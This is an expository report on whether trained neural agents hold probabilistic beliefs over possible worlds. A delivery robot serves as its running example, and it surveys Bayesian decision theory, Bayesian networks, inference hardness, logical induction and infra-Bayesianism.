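# Representing uncertainty over possible worlds in learned agents with distributed internal states

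## Beliefs, possible worlds and learned internal states

Decision theory and Bayesian epistemology represent uncertainty with probabilities. An agent that does not know which of several situations it is in assigns each one a probability, with the probabilities summing to 1, and calculates its beliefs and choices from them. Many autonomous systems built today do not use an explicit list of situations and probabilities. They are neural networks that learned through training, rather than explicit programming, how to turn what they sense into actions. Such a network contains millions or billions of numbers, none of which anyone specified as the probability of anything. It is therefore unclear whether the agent has degrees of belief about the world and, if it does, where they are and how anyone could find them.

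The two descriptions are easiest to compare on a case small enough to write out in full.

### A robot with eight possible worlds

A delivery robot is bringing a parcel to a flat on the sixth floor. It is unsure of three facts: whether the building has a power cut, whether the lift is running, and whether the customer is at home. Each fact has two answers, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each combination is a possible world: one complete way things could be, at whatever level of detail the model in use distinguishes. This model does not distinguish the weather or the colour of the doormat, so its worlds leave them out. (Philosophers disagree about what possible worlds are, and David Lewis held that they are as real as this one. The arithmetic does not depend on who is right.)

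| World | Power | Lift | Customer | Probability before | Probability after | Utility: ride up | Utility: locker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cut | stopped | home | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | cut | stopped | out | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | cut | running | home | 0.03 | 0.15 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | cut | running | out | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | on | stopped | home | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | on | stopped | out | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
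| 7 | on | running | home | 0.54 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 8 | on | running | out | 0.18 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The "before" column gives the robot's probabilities as it reaches the building. The probabilities are invented for a case in which a power cut usually stops the lift, though an emergency supply sometimes keeps it running, and the customer is at home with probability 0.75 whether or not the lift is working.

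In this format, a proposition is a claim identified with the set of possible worlds where it is true. "The lift is stopped" is the set containing worlds 1, 2, 5 and 6. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. The robot finds its credence that the lift is stopped by adding the numbers assigned to those worlds, 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.24. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists this additivity rule with two others, that no possibility gets a negative number and that the numbers for all possibilities sum to 1. Credences that obey all three rules are coherent.

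Now the robot rolls into the entrance hall and finds the lights dead. Suppose that this settles that the power is out. (A blown fuse in the hall would look the same, but the model has no worlds with blown fuses in them, and a robot that needed to allow for one would need a longer table.) Conditioning is the standard rule for what happens next. The robot drops the probability of worlds 5 to 8 to zero, because the evidence excludes them, and multiplies what is left by a common factor so that it sums to 1 again. The surviving worlds add up to 0.20, so each entry gets divided by 0.20, and the result is the "after" column. For any proposition X and evidence E with a credence above zero, the rule is

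$$Cr_{new}(X) = \frac{Cr(X \cap E)}{Cr(E)}$$

where X ∩ E is the set of worlds in which both are true. The credence that the lift is stopped jumps from 0.24 to 0.80, although the robot has not looked at the lift. The credence that the customer is at home stays at 0.75. And because the factor is the same for every survivor, the ratios between survivors do not move: world 1 was three times as probable as world 2 and still is. The encyclopedia entry treats this preservation of ratios as the essence of conditioning, on the ground that evidence which is true in two worlds alike gives no reason to favour either.

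That leaves the choice. The robot can ride up to the flat, or leave the parcel in a locker on the ground floor. Utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome, and the last two columns give it for each action in each world. The locker is a middling result whatever happens. Riding up is best when the lift runs and someone answers the door, poor when nobody does, and worthless when the robot sits in front of a dead lift and the parcel goes back to the depot. The expected utility of an action a is the average of its utilities over the worlds w, with each world counting in proportion to its probability:

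$$EU(a) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

Before the robot sees the hall, riding up scores 0.57 × 10 + 0.19 × 2 = 6.08 and the locker scores 5, so the robot would take the lift. After it sees the hall, riding up scores only 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.6, so it uses the locker instead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives two conditions for using the formula in this form. The worlds must concern things outside the agent's control, and a world and an action together must fix one outcome. The entry also uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella to show that the order of preference is not enough to settle a choice. The same is true for the robot, because raising the locker's value from 5 to 7 leaves the ranking of the outcomes unchanged but makes the locker the better choice even before the lights fail.

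The norms of Bayesian epistemology constrain credences, not the mechanism that computes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that credences should change "as if" by zeroing and rescaling, and adds that other procedures could have the same effect. If a trained network updates its credences in this way, it must be using one of those other procedures.

### The same robot run by a trained network

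A neural network can replace the table. It takes in camera images and motor readings, updates a long vector of numbers, and outputs a command to the wheels. Nobody has labelled any entry of the vector "world 3" or "lift stopped".

A network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and each unit has a current value, called its activation. A unit computes its activation from those of the units that feed into it, each multiplied by the weight of the connection. Weights can be negative, in which case activity in the sending unit inhibits the receiving one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Training adjusts the weights over many examples. Once the robot is at work, the weights usually stay fixed and only the activations change. So if the network has anything like the "before" column, the knowledge behind it, such as that power cuts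 tend to stop lifts, must be stored in the weights, while the jump from 0.24 to 0.80 in the dark hall must be a change in activations.

In the simplest design the network carries a vector h from one moment to the next and combines it with each new observation o:

$$h_{new} = f(h_{old}, o)$$

Here f stands for the whole computation that the weights determine, and the vector h is the robot's internal state, meaning its network's activations at a given moment. The latent state is the unobserved state of the environment, in this case the building: whether the power is out, whether the lift runs, and who is at home. The difficulty is how the internal state relates to the latent state.

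The literature sometimes blurs this distinction. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a thermostat with two "belief states", off and heating, in an environment that may be cold, comfortable or hot. In this report's terms, these are internal states. "Heating" tends to go with a cold room, so it carries some information about the latent state, but it is not a probability distribution over temperatures. From here on, "belief state" means a probability distribution over latent states given everything observed so far. The "after" column is a belief state, but we still have to find out whether the vector h is one or contains one.

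The answer would be obvious in a network with eight units, one for each world, if each unit's activation equaled that world's probability. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a scheme with one unit per item a local representation. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps to represent many items. A conventional computer keeps an item at an address even when it is not in use, whereas an inactive pattern in a distributed memory does not exist anywhere. The network can recreate the pattern because training has changed the connection strengths, but each connection helps to store many patterns, so no pattern is stored in a single place.

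The authors' example of what follows from this is about apes. Teach such a network that chimpanzees like onions, and it also becomes more inclined to treat gorillas as liking onions, because the patterns for the two apes overlap and the changed connections act on both. Nobody has to add a rule for generalising. That is useful, and it is also quite unlike editing a table, where changing one row leaves the others alone unless some further rule reaches them. (The apes concern learning, which alters weights. The robot in the hall is only updating its activations, but there too a single observation may shift hundreds of units at once.)

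Most large language models, and a growing number of agents, are transformers, which have no single vector that passes from one moment to the next. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are small chunks of text or other input, and keeps a vector for each position in the sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Components called attention heads copy information from the stream at one position to the stream at another, so the dark hall, several observations back, could still affect what the robot does at the lift door.

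The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and layers can use different subspaces of it as separate channels. *Talking Heads* (2024) traces one such channel in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to a subspace of only three dimensions. But the individual coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read and write it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Reading a single coordinate to find what the network represents about the lift therefore won't work as a general method. If the stream contains a number for "the lift is stopped", it may well lie along a direction that mixes many coordinates, or in no single direction at all.

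### Cost, equivalence and manner of speaking

The question of whether the network has beliefs over possible worlds combines three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether any agent would have enough memory and computation to use the explicit format, in which every world has its own labelled entry. A table for three true-or-false facts needs eight rows, and one for thirty needs over a billion. A coherent agent must also give credence 1 to every logical truth, however hard the proof. If no agent can meet these demands, the lack of such a table in a trained network is not a defect. According to *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, an essay on LessWrong, most people picture a Bayesian agent as a system that enumerates every state of the world, loops over all of them at each observation and averages utility over them all, although the usual definition only requires the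 agent to *behave* as if it did. The essay describes something more like a program that reuses pieces of a causal model and whose updates die out before they reach most of those pieces. To choose between options, it needs only the difference in their expected utility, so it can ignore the parts of the world that the choice doesn't affect.

Another question is whether something equivalent to the table exists inside trained networks, whatever it looks like. "Equivalent" needs a definition, and a reasonable one runs as follows. There is a readout D, a function from internal states to probability distributions over the eight worlds, such that reading and updating can happen in either order:

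$$D(f(h, o)) = D(h)\ \text{conditioned on}\ o$$

We can read off the network's distribution after it observes the dark hall, or read it off beforehand and condition it on that observation by hand. If the results agree, for this observation and all others the robot might meet, the network is tracking the worlds even though it has no separate entry for any of them. In practice, approximate agreement would be enough. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) develops a related scheme for all-or-nothing beliefs. It maps network states to sets of interpretations, understood as the possible worlds in which the network's beliefs hold, and covers both distributed encodings and those where one neuron represents one claim. But a set does not record how probable each world is. After the lights fail, the robot's set would contain worlds 1 to 4, without showing that world 1 is twelve times as probable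 as world 4.

A definition like this may also be too easy to meet. A sufficiently complicated D could do all the inference itself and decode "beliefs" from almost any vector that records the observations, even a stored video of the entrance hall. Successful decoding is therefore stronger evidence of beliefs in the network when D is simple, and stronger still when the network demonstrably uses the information that D decodes.

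Researchers disagree about whether learned agents need to represent beliefs as propositions. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review, lists activation vectors "with no explicit discrete symbols" as one accepted format for representing mental states, alongside structured propositions and probability distributions. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) argues that language models' credences attach to phrasings rather than propositions. In the robot's table, "the lift is stopped" and "the elevator is not running" are true in the same four worlds, so they must have the same credence, but a system that stores associations between strings of words can give them different ones. The paper concludes that language models will not reach superhuman intelligence unless their knowledge takes the form of propositions with stable identities and coherent credences. A pure language model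 would refute this, according to the paper, if its credences stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation and carried over to everything a belief entails.

That is a fair test. The argument leading up to it is weaker because it assumes that these networks store only associations between strings, which is the point in dispute. The paper also allows that fragments of the better format may already exist implicitly in the weights. Forty years earlier, Hinton and colleagues had treated distributed representations as one way of implementing more abstract schemes, not as a rival to them. They warned that the abstract scheme may capture only the coarse features of what the network does. If this holds for credences, a network could have something like them and still depart from the probability calculus in the details.

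The robot example gives a reason to doubt that networks literally have credences. Since the customer is at home with probability 0.75 regardless, riding up is worth 8 times the probability that the lift is running, and it beats the locker whenever that probability exceeds 0.625. A robot that tracked only this probability would make all the same choices as the robot with the table. A commenter under the LessWrong essay suggests that training often does something similar, reducing the full Bayesian calculation to one summary number and a threshold test. Even a light sensor wired to a switch would match the Bayesian robot's choices in this task, because the lift is running with probability 0.9 when the lights are on and 0.2 when they are off. The switch would only need to select the lift when it is bright and the locker when it is dark, and it seems silly to say that such a switch has a credence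 of 0.80 in anything.

The reference article *Decision Theory* on Encyclopedia.com explains that orthodox decision theory offers expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself, so rational agents "merely act as if they maximize" it. The robot with the switch meets this standard as long as the task stays the same, but the two robots behave differently when the task changes. If the lockers are nearly full, so that leaving the parcel there is worth 1 instead of 5, the robot with the table rides up even in the dark, because riding up has an expected value of 1.6. If it hears the lift motor humming, it conditions on that as well and rides up for an expected 8. The robot with the switch goes to the locker in both cases. A credence helps explain what an agent will do if it can combine with new evidence and new goals, but not if it merely redescribes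 one habit.

This matters in practice for agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that tries to say in general terms what it is for a system to have beliefs and goals and to choose well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that decision theory is as much a theory of beliefs and desires as of choice, but theories of choice in agent foundations mostly take the beliefs as given. *World model*, a page of an agent foundations wiki, describes an agent that starts with a class of possible worlds and does something close to Bayesian updating on them. It acknowledges that the field studies the learning process less than one might expect. Results derived for such an agent apply to a trained network only to the extent that the network resembles it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) tries to close part of this gap by proving that sufficiently flexible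 goal-directed agents must acquire a world model, meaning an approximation of the probabilities with which actions lead from one state of the environment to another. A robot could have an excellent model of this kind, including how often lifts fail in a power cut, and still have no credence about whether a particular lift is stopped tonight.

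## What explicit beliefs over worlds or sentences demand

The delivery robot's table follows a format that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which separates states, outcomes and acts. A state describes the world and leaves out nothing relevant, so it is a possible world. An outcome is what the agent ends up with. An act is a function that gives an outcome for every state. The act "ride up" is therefore a column of eight entries: a parcel sent back to the depot in the four worlds where the lift has stopped, a delivery in the two where the lift runs and the customer is in, and a wasted trip in the two where the lift runs and the customer is out. The agent stores a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, and it averages the utilities in the column, weighted by probability, as the robot did.

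Savage derived the probabilities from the agent's preferences between acts. He counted every function from states to outcomes as an act and required the agent to have a preference between any two. The robot has four outcomes (delivery, wasted trip, depot, locker), so eight states yield 4^8 = 65,536 acts. In one of them, the robot hands the parcel to the customer in a world where the customer is out. The robot will never have that option, but Savage's agent must still rank it against the others.

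Savage knew that nobody could describe a complete state. Taken to its extreme, "look before you leap" would require a person to choose one policy for a whole life in advance, and he thought people couldn't plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. Agents instead work in what he called small worlds. Each state of a small world groups together many states of the full or "grand" world, and each of its outcomes is still a gamble in the grand world. The robot's value of 5 for the locker already averages over thefts, jammed doors and customers who lose the code. Savage found that a small world can satisfy all his postulates and still give events different probabilities from those of the grand world. He thought the danger was remote, but he had no workable test for whether a given small world avoided it.

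Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) drops the division between states, outcomes and acts. They all become propositions, and the agent has a credence in each. The value of an act A is the average utility of the worlds, weighted by the agent's credences on the supposition that A is true:

$$V(A) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid A)\,U(w)$$

The worlds must now record what the agent does, so the robot's eight rows become sixteen. But the agent no longer has to rank the 65,536 acts, because it ranks only claims that it thinks might be true. In the version for which Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics, any proposition with a credence above zero divides into narrower ones, so there is no finest level of detail at which to list worlds.

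Jeffrey's agent does need credences about its own choices, which causes a problem when it already knows what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss this problem in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what goes wrong when an agent is part of the world it reasons about. If the robot is certain that it will use the locker, its credence in "ride up" is 0, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no value for riding up.

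A third format attaches probabilities to sentences in a formal language instead of to sets of worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, most proposed models of belief use one or the other. The logician Haim Gaifman worked out in 1964 what coherence requires of probabilities on sentences. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, restate his conditions for a set of axioms:

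- a sentence that the axioms prove has probability 1;
- a sentence that they refute has probability 0;
- if they prove that two sentences are not both true, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of the two probabilities.

Gaifman showed that any numbers that meet these conditions come from a probability distribution over worlds, where a world is a consistent assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. So for an agent that meets all the conditions, sentences and worlds are two ways of writing down the same beliefs. But an agent that has not yet found all the proofs may give sentences probabilities that don't match any distribution over worlds.

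| Format | What has a probability | Entries for n yes-or-no facts | What the agent must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | states outside the agent's control | 2^n | the average utility of each act over all states |
| Jeffrey | propositions, including those about the agent's acts | 2^n for each available act | the same average, on the supposition that the agent performs the act |
| Gaifman | sentences | one per sentence, without limit | which sentences the axioms prove, refute or make incompatible |

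### Three hundred facts

Suppose the robot's building has sixty flats and the robot tracks five yes-or-no facts about each. If the 300 facts can be true or false in any combination, there are 2^300 possible worlds, or about 2 × 10^90. A table with one row per world would have about twenty billion times as many rows as there are atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at around 10^80.

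The philosopher Gilbert Harman used this arithmetic to argue against degrees of belief as an account of human reasoning. In *Change in View* (1986, reprinted online in 2012), he says that to update its credence in X by conditioning on whatever evidence turns up, an agent must already have a prior probability for X together with each possible combination of evidence. Ten possible pieces of evidence, each true or false, make 1,024 combinations for every X, and each further piece doubles the number. Harman concluded that people mostly either believe things or don't, and revise their beliefs in some other way.

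The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that the agent must record each number separately. The agent could instead store a rule that generates the numbers. The simplest rule gives every world the same probability, but this makes learning impossible. Suppose each of the robot's eight worlds has probability 1/8. Seeing that the entrance hall is dark rules out four of them, but the lift is stopped in exactly two of the remaining four, so the robot's credence that the lift is stopped stays at 0.5. A useful rule has to be short and still capture which facts bear on which others.

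Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, are rules of this kind. (A Bayesian network is a diagram with numbers attached. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with neural networks.) Each fact is a node, and arrows run into it from the facts that directly affect it, called its parents. Each node stores the probability that its fact is true for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a whole world is the product of one entry from each node:

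$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

One arrow, from the power to the lift, and four probabilities are enough to specify the robot's beliefs on arrival. The power is out with probability 0.20. The lift is stopped with probability 0.80 if the power is out and 0.10 if the power is on. The customer is at home with probability 0.75. World 1 therefore has probability 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.12, as in the table, and the same method gives the other seven rows.

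The network here stores four numbers instead of seven (the eighth row follows from the others, since they sum to 1), and the saving grows quickly with more variables. With 30 yes-or-no variables and at most three parents each, every variable has at most 2^3 = 8 combinations of parent values, so the network stores at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers, while the full table needs over a billion. Under the same limit, the building with 300 facts would need at most 2,400. Harman's explosion therefore results from storing beliefs as a full table, not from having beliefs that imply a probability for every world.

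The saving comes from the world having few direct dependencies, though. If the thirtieth variable depended directly on all the other twenty-nine, its node alone would need 2^29 entries, over half a billion. Evidence can also make independent variables dependent. Suppose door jams and power cuts are independent, and either can stop the lift. Once the robot knows that the lift has stopped, learning that the power is on makes a jam more likely. So beliefs that split into separate parts before an observation may not split afterwards, which matters for the transformers in which researchers have found beliefs factored in this way.

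### Small to store and hard to use

A short description of a probability distribution does not guarantee a quick way to compute answers from it. Three theorems from the late 1980s and early 1990s establish this. They concern polynomial time, meaning a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such a method.

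Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Even deciding whether a given variable has any chance at all of being true is NP-complete, which means NP-hard and itself in NP. His proof turns a logic puzzle into a Bayesian network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the letters satisfies all of them. Make each letter a node that is true with probability 1/2. Give each clause a node with its three letters as parents, true exactly when the clause holds. Then add a chain of nodes, each of which is true if the previous one is and the next clause also holds. The last node in the chain is true with probability

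$$P(\text{last node true}) = \frac{\text{number of assignments that satisfy every clause}}{2^n}$$

for n letters. This is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No node in the construction has more than three parents, so the difficulty affects the very networks that are so cheap to store.

Unconditional probabilities are easy to approximate by simulating the building ten thousand times and counting how often the lift stops. Conditional probabilities are harder, because the simulation has to discard every run that disagrees with the evidence, and if the evidence is improbable it may discard all of them. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 is NP-hard, so the difficulty is not limited to simulation. Always answering "0.5" guarantees an error of at most 1/2, so even a slight fixed improvement on that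 guarantee is NP-hard.

The puzzle again shows why. A procedure can take as evidence that the last node is true, so that every clause holds, and estimate the probability that letter A is true with an error below 1/2. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the real probability is above zero, so some solution has A true. If the estimate is below 1/2, the real probability is below one, so some solution has A false. The procedure fixes A accordingly, adds it to the evidence, and moves on to B. After n rough estimates, it has found a solution if there was one.

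Choosing actions requires still more computation. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis (1987) studied agents that act over many steps in an environment they can only partly observe. They proved that deciding whether some policy achieves an expected cost of zero within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, a class that includes all of NP. If the agent can see the state at every step, the corresponding problem takes polynomial time. The input lists every state explicitly, so updating a probability distribution over the states takes little computation here. The problem is hard because the agent must plan for every sequence of observations it might receive, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps.

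These are worst-case results, and large classes of problems are easy. If a Bayesian network is a tree, meaning that no two nodes are connected by more than one path, Pearl's message-passing method gives exact answers in time proportional to the network's size. Networks that are nearly trees take only somewhat longer. Approximation is also fast when there are few observations and none of the stored probabilities is close to zero, because enough simulated runs then agree with the evidence.

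### Whether 8,051 is prime

Even if the agent had time to add up its own numbers, it would still have to meet another requirement of the possible-worlds format.

If someone without a calculator is asked whether 8,051 is prime, a sensible starting credence is 0.11, because about one in nine numbers of that size is prime. A quick check shows that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it. About 42% of numbers near 8,000 that pass this check are prime, so the credence should rise to 0.42. Then the person notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals 83 × 97, and the credence drops to 0, even though the person has observed nothing new about the world since being asked.

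A distribution over possible worlds cannot represent uncertainty about logical or mathematical truths. 8,051 is not prime in any possible world, so "8,051 is prime" is the empty set and has probability 0 from the start. "8,051 is not prime" is the set of all worlds, which makes it the same proposition as "2 + 2 = 4". An agent with beliefs of this kind is logically omniscient, meaning it is certain of every logical and mathematical truth. Garrabrant and colleagues derive the same result from the probability axioms. Let φ be any mathematical truth, such as a correct claim about the 87,653rd digit of π. Since φ is true, so is "if 1 + 1 = 2 then φ", and a claim can't be more probable than something it implies. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

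In *Probability and Propositions*, the philosopher David Chalmers gives a case where this leads to bad advice about ordinary facts. Evidence E implies a claim F, but only with the help of a complicated logical truth L. Suppose the robot reads a notice in the entrance hall that the lift will run tonight if 8,051 is not prime. The Bayesian rule requires the robot to become certain at once that the lift will run, but a robot that hasn't factored the number shouldn't be certain.

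A similar problem arises with names if a proposition depends only on which objects it is about. In another of Chalmers's cases, Utterson has a credence of 0.1 that Dr Jekyll has schizophrenia, and would raise it to 0.9 on learning that Jekyll has a certain property Q. He then sees that Mr Hyde has Q. Jekyll is Hyde, so on this view Utterson has learned that Jekyll has Q and should move to 0.9, even though he has no evidence that the two are the same man. Chalmers concludes that credences attach to something finer-grained than facts about objects. The mathematical case is harder to repair this way. One can add impossible worlds, including some where 8,051 is prime, but an impossible world is only a list of sentences marked true or false, so adding them turns the worlds format into the sentence format.

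An agent that attaches probabilities to sentences can assign 0.42 to "8,051 is prime" and 0 to "2 + 2 = 5", because they are different strings. But this assignment breaks Gaifman's conditions, which the numbers must satisfy to be probabilities. The agent can't satisfy all of those conditions either. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Starting from inconsistent probabilities and conditioning on each new theorem doesn't fix the problem, because the beliefs can swing back and forth instead of settling. A computable agent therefore needs a weaker standard for good credences while it is still learning theorems.

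### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* proposes such a standard, based on an old argument for the probability axioms. If someone's credences are incoherent, a bookmaker can offer them a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem fair to them but together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker would also need logical omniscience to spot every Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore ask only that credences be safe from bookmakers with limited computing time.

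Each day, a deductive process adds a few proved sentences to a published list. The reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence, which is its credence that day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. On day n, traders see n and all prices so far, and place orders. Each trader must compute its strategy in time polynomial in n, and its orders must change continuously as prices change.

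The continuity rule is needed because of sentences like "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". At 49 cents the sentence is true and everyone should buy, while at 50 cents it is false and everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance the market. With continuous strategies, they neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

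The authors value a trader's holdings by all the truth assignments that basic logic has not yet ruled out, given the proofs published so far. A trader T exploits the prices P if the set of these valuations over all days,

$$\left\{\, W\!\left(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(P)\right) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with the proofs up to day } n \right\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a bounded amount and stands to gain without bound. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices, and a reasoner that satisfies it is a logical inductor.

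Suppose the reasoner prices "8,051 is prime" at 42 cents forever, and a trader sells one share a day at that price. Until the factors 83 and 97 are found, the sentence might still be true, and the trader could lose 58 cents a share. Once the disproof is published, that risk disappears, and the trader's profit grows by 42 cents a day without limit. So a logical inductor has to lower the price eventually.

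Similar arguments show that a logical inductor's prices become coherent in the limit of infinitely many days. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price converges. If the limiting prices broke one of Gaifman's three conditions, some trader could profit from the gap every day, so the limiting prices satisfy all three and form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms.

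*Logical Induction* notes that it is easy to give probability 1 to all and only the provable sentences in the limit. A program can start every sentence at 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appears. A logical inductor also learns to give theorems high probability before their proofs are found. For any sequence of theorems that a program can write out quickly, however long their proofs are, the probability it gives the n-th theorem on day n approaches 1. For instance, if a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, a logical inductor comes to expect this of each new run long before anyone could finish the run. If late digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, it learns to give about 10% to the claim that a given far-off digit is a 7.

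"Logical Induction" also proves that a computable logical inductor exists, by constructing one. The algorithm lists all the polynomial-time traders, gives each one a budget, and adds them up into a single trader in which later traders count for less. On day n, it looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars in any world. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and the algorithm finds them by brute force. Since the daily amounts add up to less than $1, no trader on the list exploits the market.

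To test one candidate list of prices, the algorithm as written checks every assignment of true and false to the sentences that the combined trader deals in that day. For 300 sentences, that means 2^300 assignments, so the inner loop has to go through the kind of enormous table that the sentence format seemed to avoid. "Logical Induction" gives no running time, since it depends on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. The paper does prove that no program can predict how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of a given theorem. With such a program, we could wait until the predicted day for any sentence and conclude that it has no proof if its price was still low. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable, which logicians know to be impossible in general.

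A weakness that matters more here is that the criterion requires very little on any particular day. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so its credence on day ten million that 8,051 is prime could be anything. The choice of polynomial time for the traders is also fairly arbitrary. The Alignment Forum post *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that looking at a polynomial-time inductor only on days 2^(2^n) yields one that even exponential-time traders can't exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", which seems fair. Logical induction proves that sensible credences are possible without omniscience, but it gives no way to tell whether a particular network has them at a particular time.

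### Agents smaller than their worlds

Conditioning works by ruling out false hypotheses, so it helps if one of the hypotheses is true. Bayesian theory usually assumes this condition, called realizability, which requires the process that generates the observations to have a prior probability above zero. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its environment can't rely on this assumption, because an exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would be as big as the whole agent and leave no room for anything else.

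Bayesian updating keeps one guarantee without realizability. If a hypothesis h has prior probability π(h), the agent assigns any sequence of observations at least π(h) times the probability that h assigns it. The agent's total prediction error, measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to the observations, therefore never exceeds that of h by more than log₂(1/π(h)) bits. For a hypothesis with a prior of 1/8, the difference is at most three bits, however long the sequence.

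That guarantee helps only if one of the experts is good. Suppose the robot considers just two hypotheses about a lift, that it runs on 90% of days and that it runs on 10% of days, and gives them equal probability at first. In fact the lift runs on half of all days, at random. Each day it runs multiplies the odds in favour of "90%" by 9, and each day it doesn't run divides them by 9. After a hundred days, the numbers of running and non-running days typically differ by about ten, so the robot favours one hypothesis at odds of 9^10, or roughly 3.5 billion to one. Later it becomes just as sure of the other, and it keeps switching between them forever. The robot never does more than one bit worse than its better expert, as promised, but it is almost always nearly certain of something false. Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can go wrong, including estimates of latent variables and causal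 structure, which are among the things we would most like a trained agent to get right.

An agent can be smaller than the universe and still hold a short, correct description of the universe's laws and starting conditions. But it can't work out all the consequences, so it faces logical uncertainty, as with 8,051. An agent that uses small worlds can easily include the truth. The robot's eight coarse worlds, for example, cover every case, so one of them is always correct. The error then lies in the probabilities that connect those worlds to observations. When a blown fuse darkens the entrance hall, the true world is still on the robot's list, but the robot rules it out because it has assumed that only a power cut can turn off the lights.

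Infra-Bayesianism is one reply to the problem. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020 in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. In their approach a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected utility over the set C:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in C}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U]$$

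If the robot's hypothesis is that the lift's chance of running on each day is between 0.3 and 0.7, the real lift, with its chance of 0.5, satisfies it even though the robot has no specific model of that lift. Riding up is worth 8 times the chance that the lift runs, which is 2.4 in the worst case, so the robot uses the locker for a certain 5. Updating also changes, because the agent must remember how much utility was at stake in the possibilities it has ruled out to keep its later choices consistent with its earlier plans, and plain conditioning discards that information.

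This requires only a true partial description instead of a true hypothesis, and a small agent can hope to meet that requirement. But it also makes the agent cautious. If the range were 0.3 to 0.9 and the real chance were 0.8, the robot would still choose the locker, even though riding up would be worth 6.4. The weaker requirement also doesn't by itself reduce storage or computation, because an arbitrary set of distributions takes at least as much space to describe as a single one.

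### What hardness means for a trained network

A trained network doesn't store 2 × 10^90 numbers, keep prices for infinitely many sentences or contain a model of the whole world. One could conclude that the ideal Bayesian agent is the wrong thing to compare it with. *Against strong bayesianism*, an essay on LessWrong, argues for this view by analogy with Blockhead, a hypothetical machine that looks up the best action for every sequence of inputs in one gigantic table. Blockhead behaves perfectly, but it would be a poor guide to intelligent systems because looking up an answer is a different kind of process from thinking. The essay argues that an ideal Bayesian that simulates every possible universe is likewise a different kind of thing from a reasoner with limits, so we shouldn't expect much insight from comparing them.

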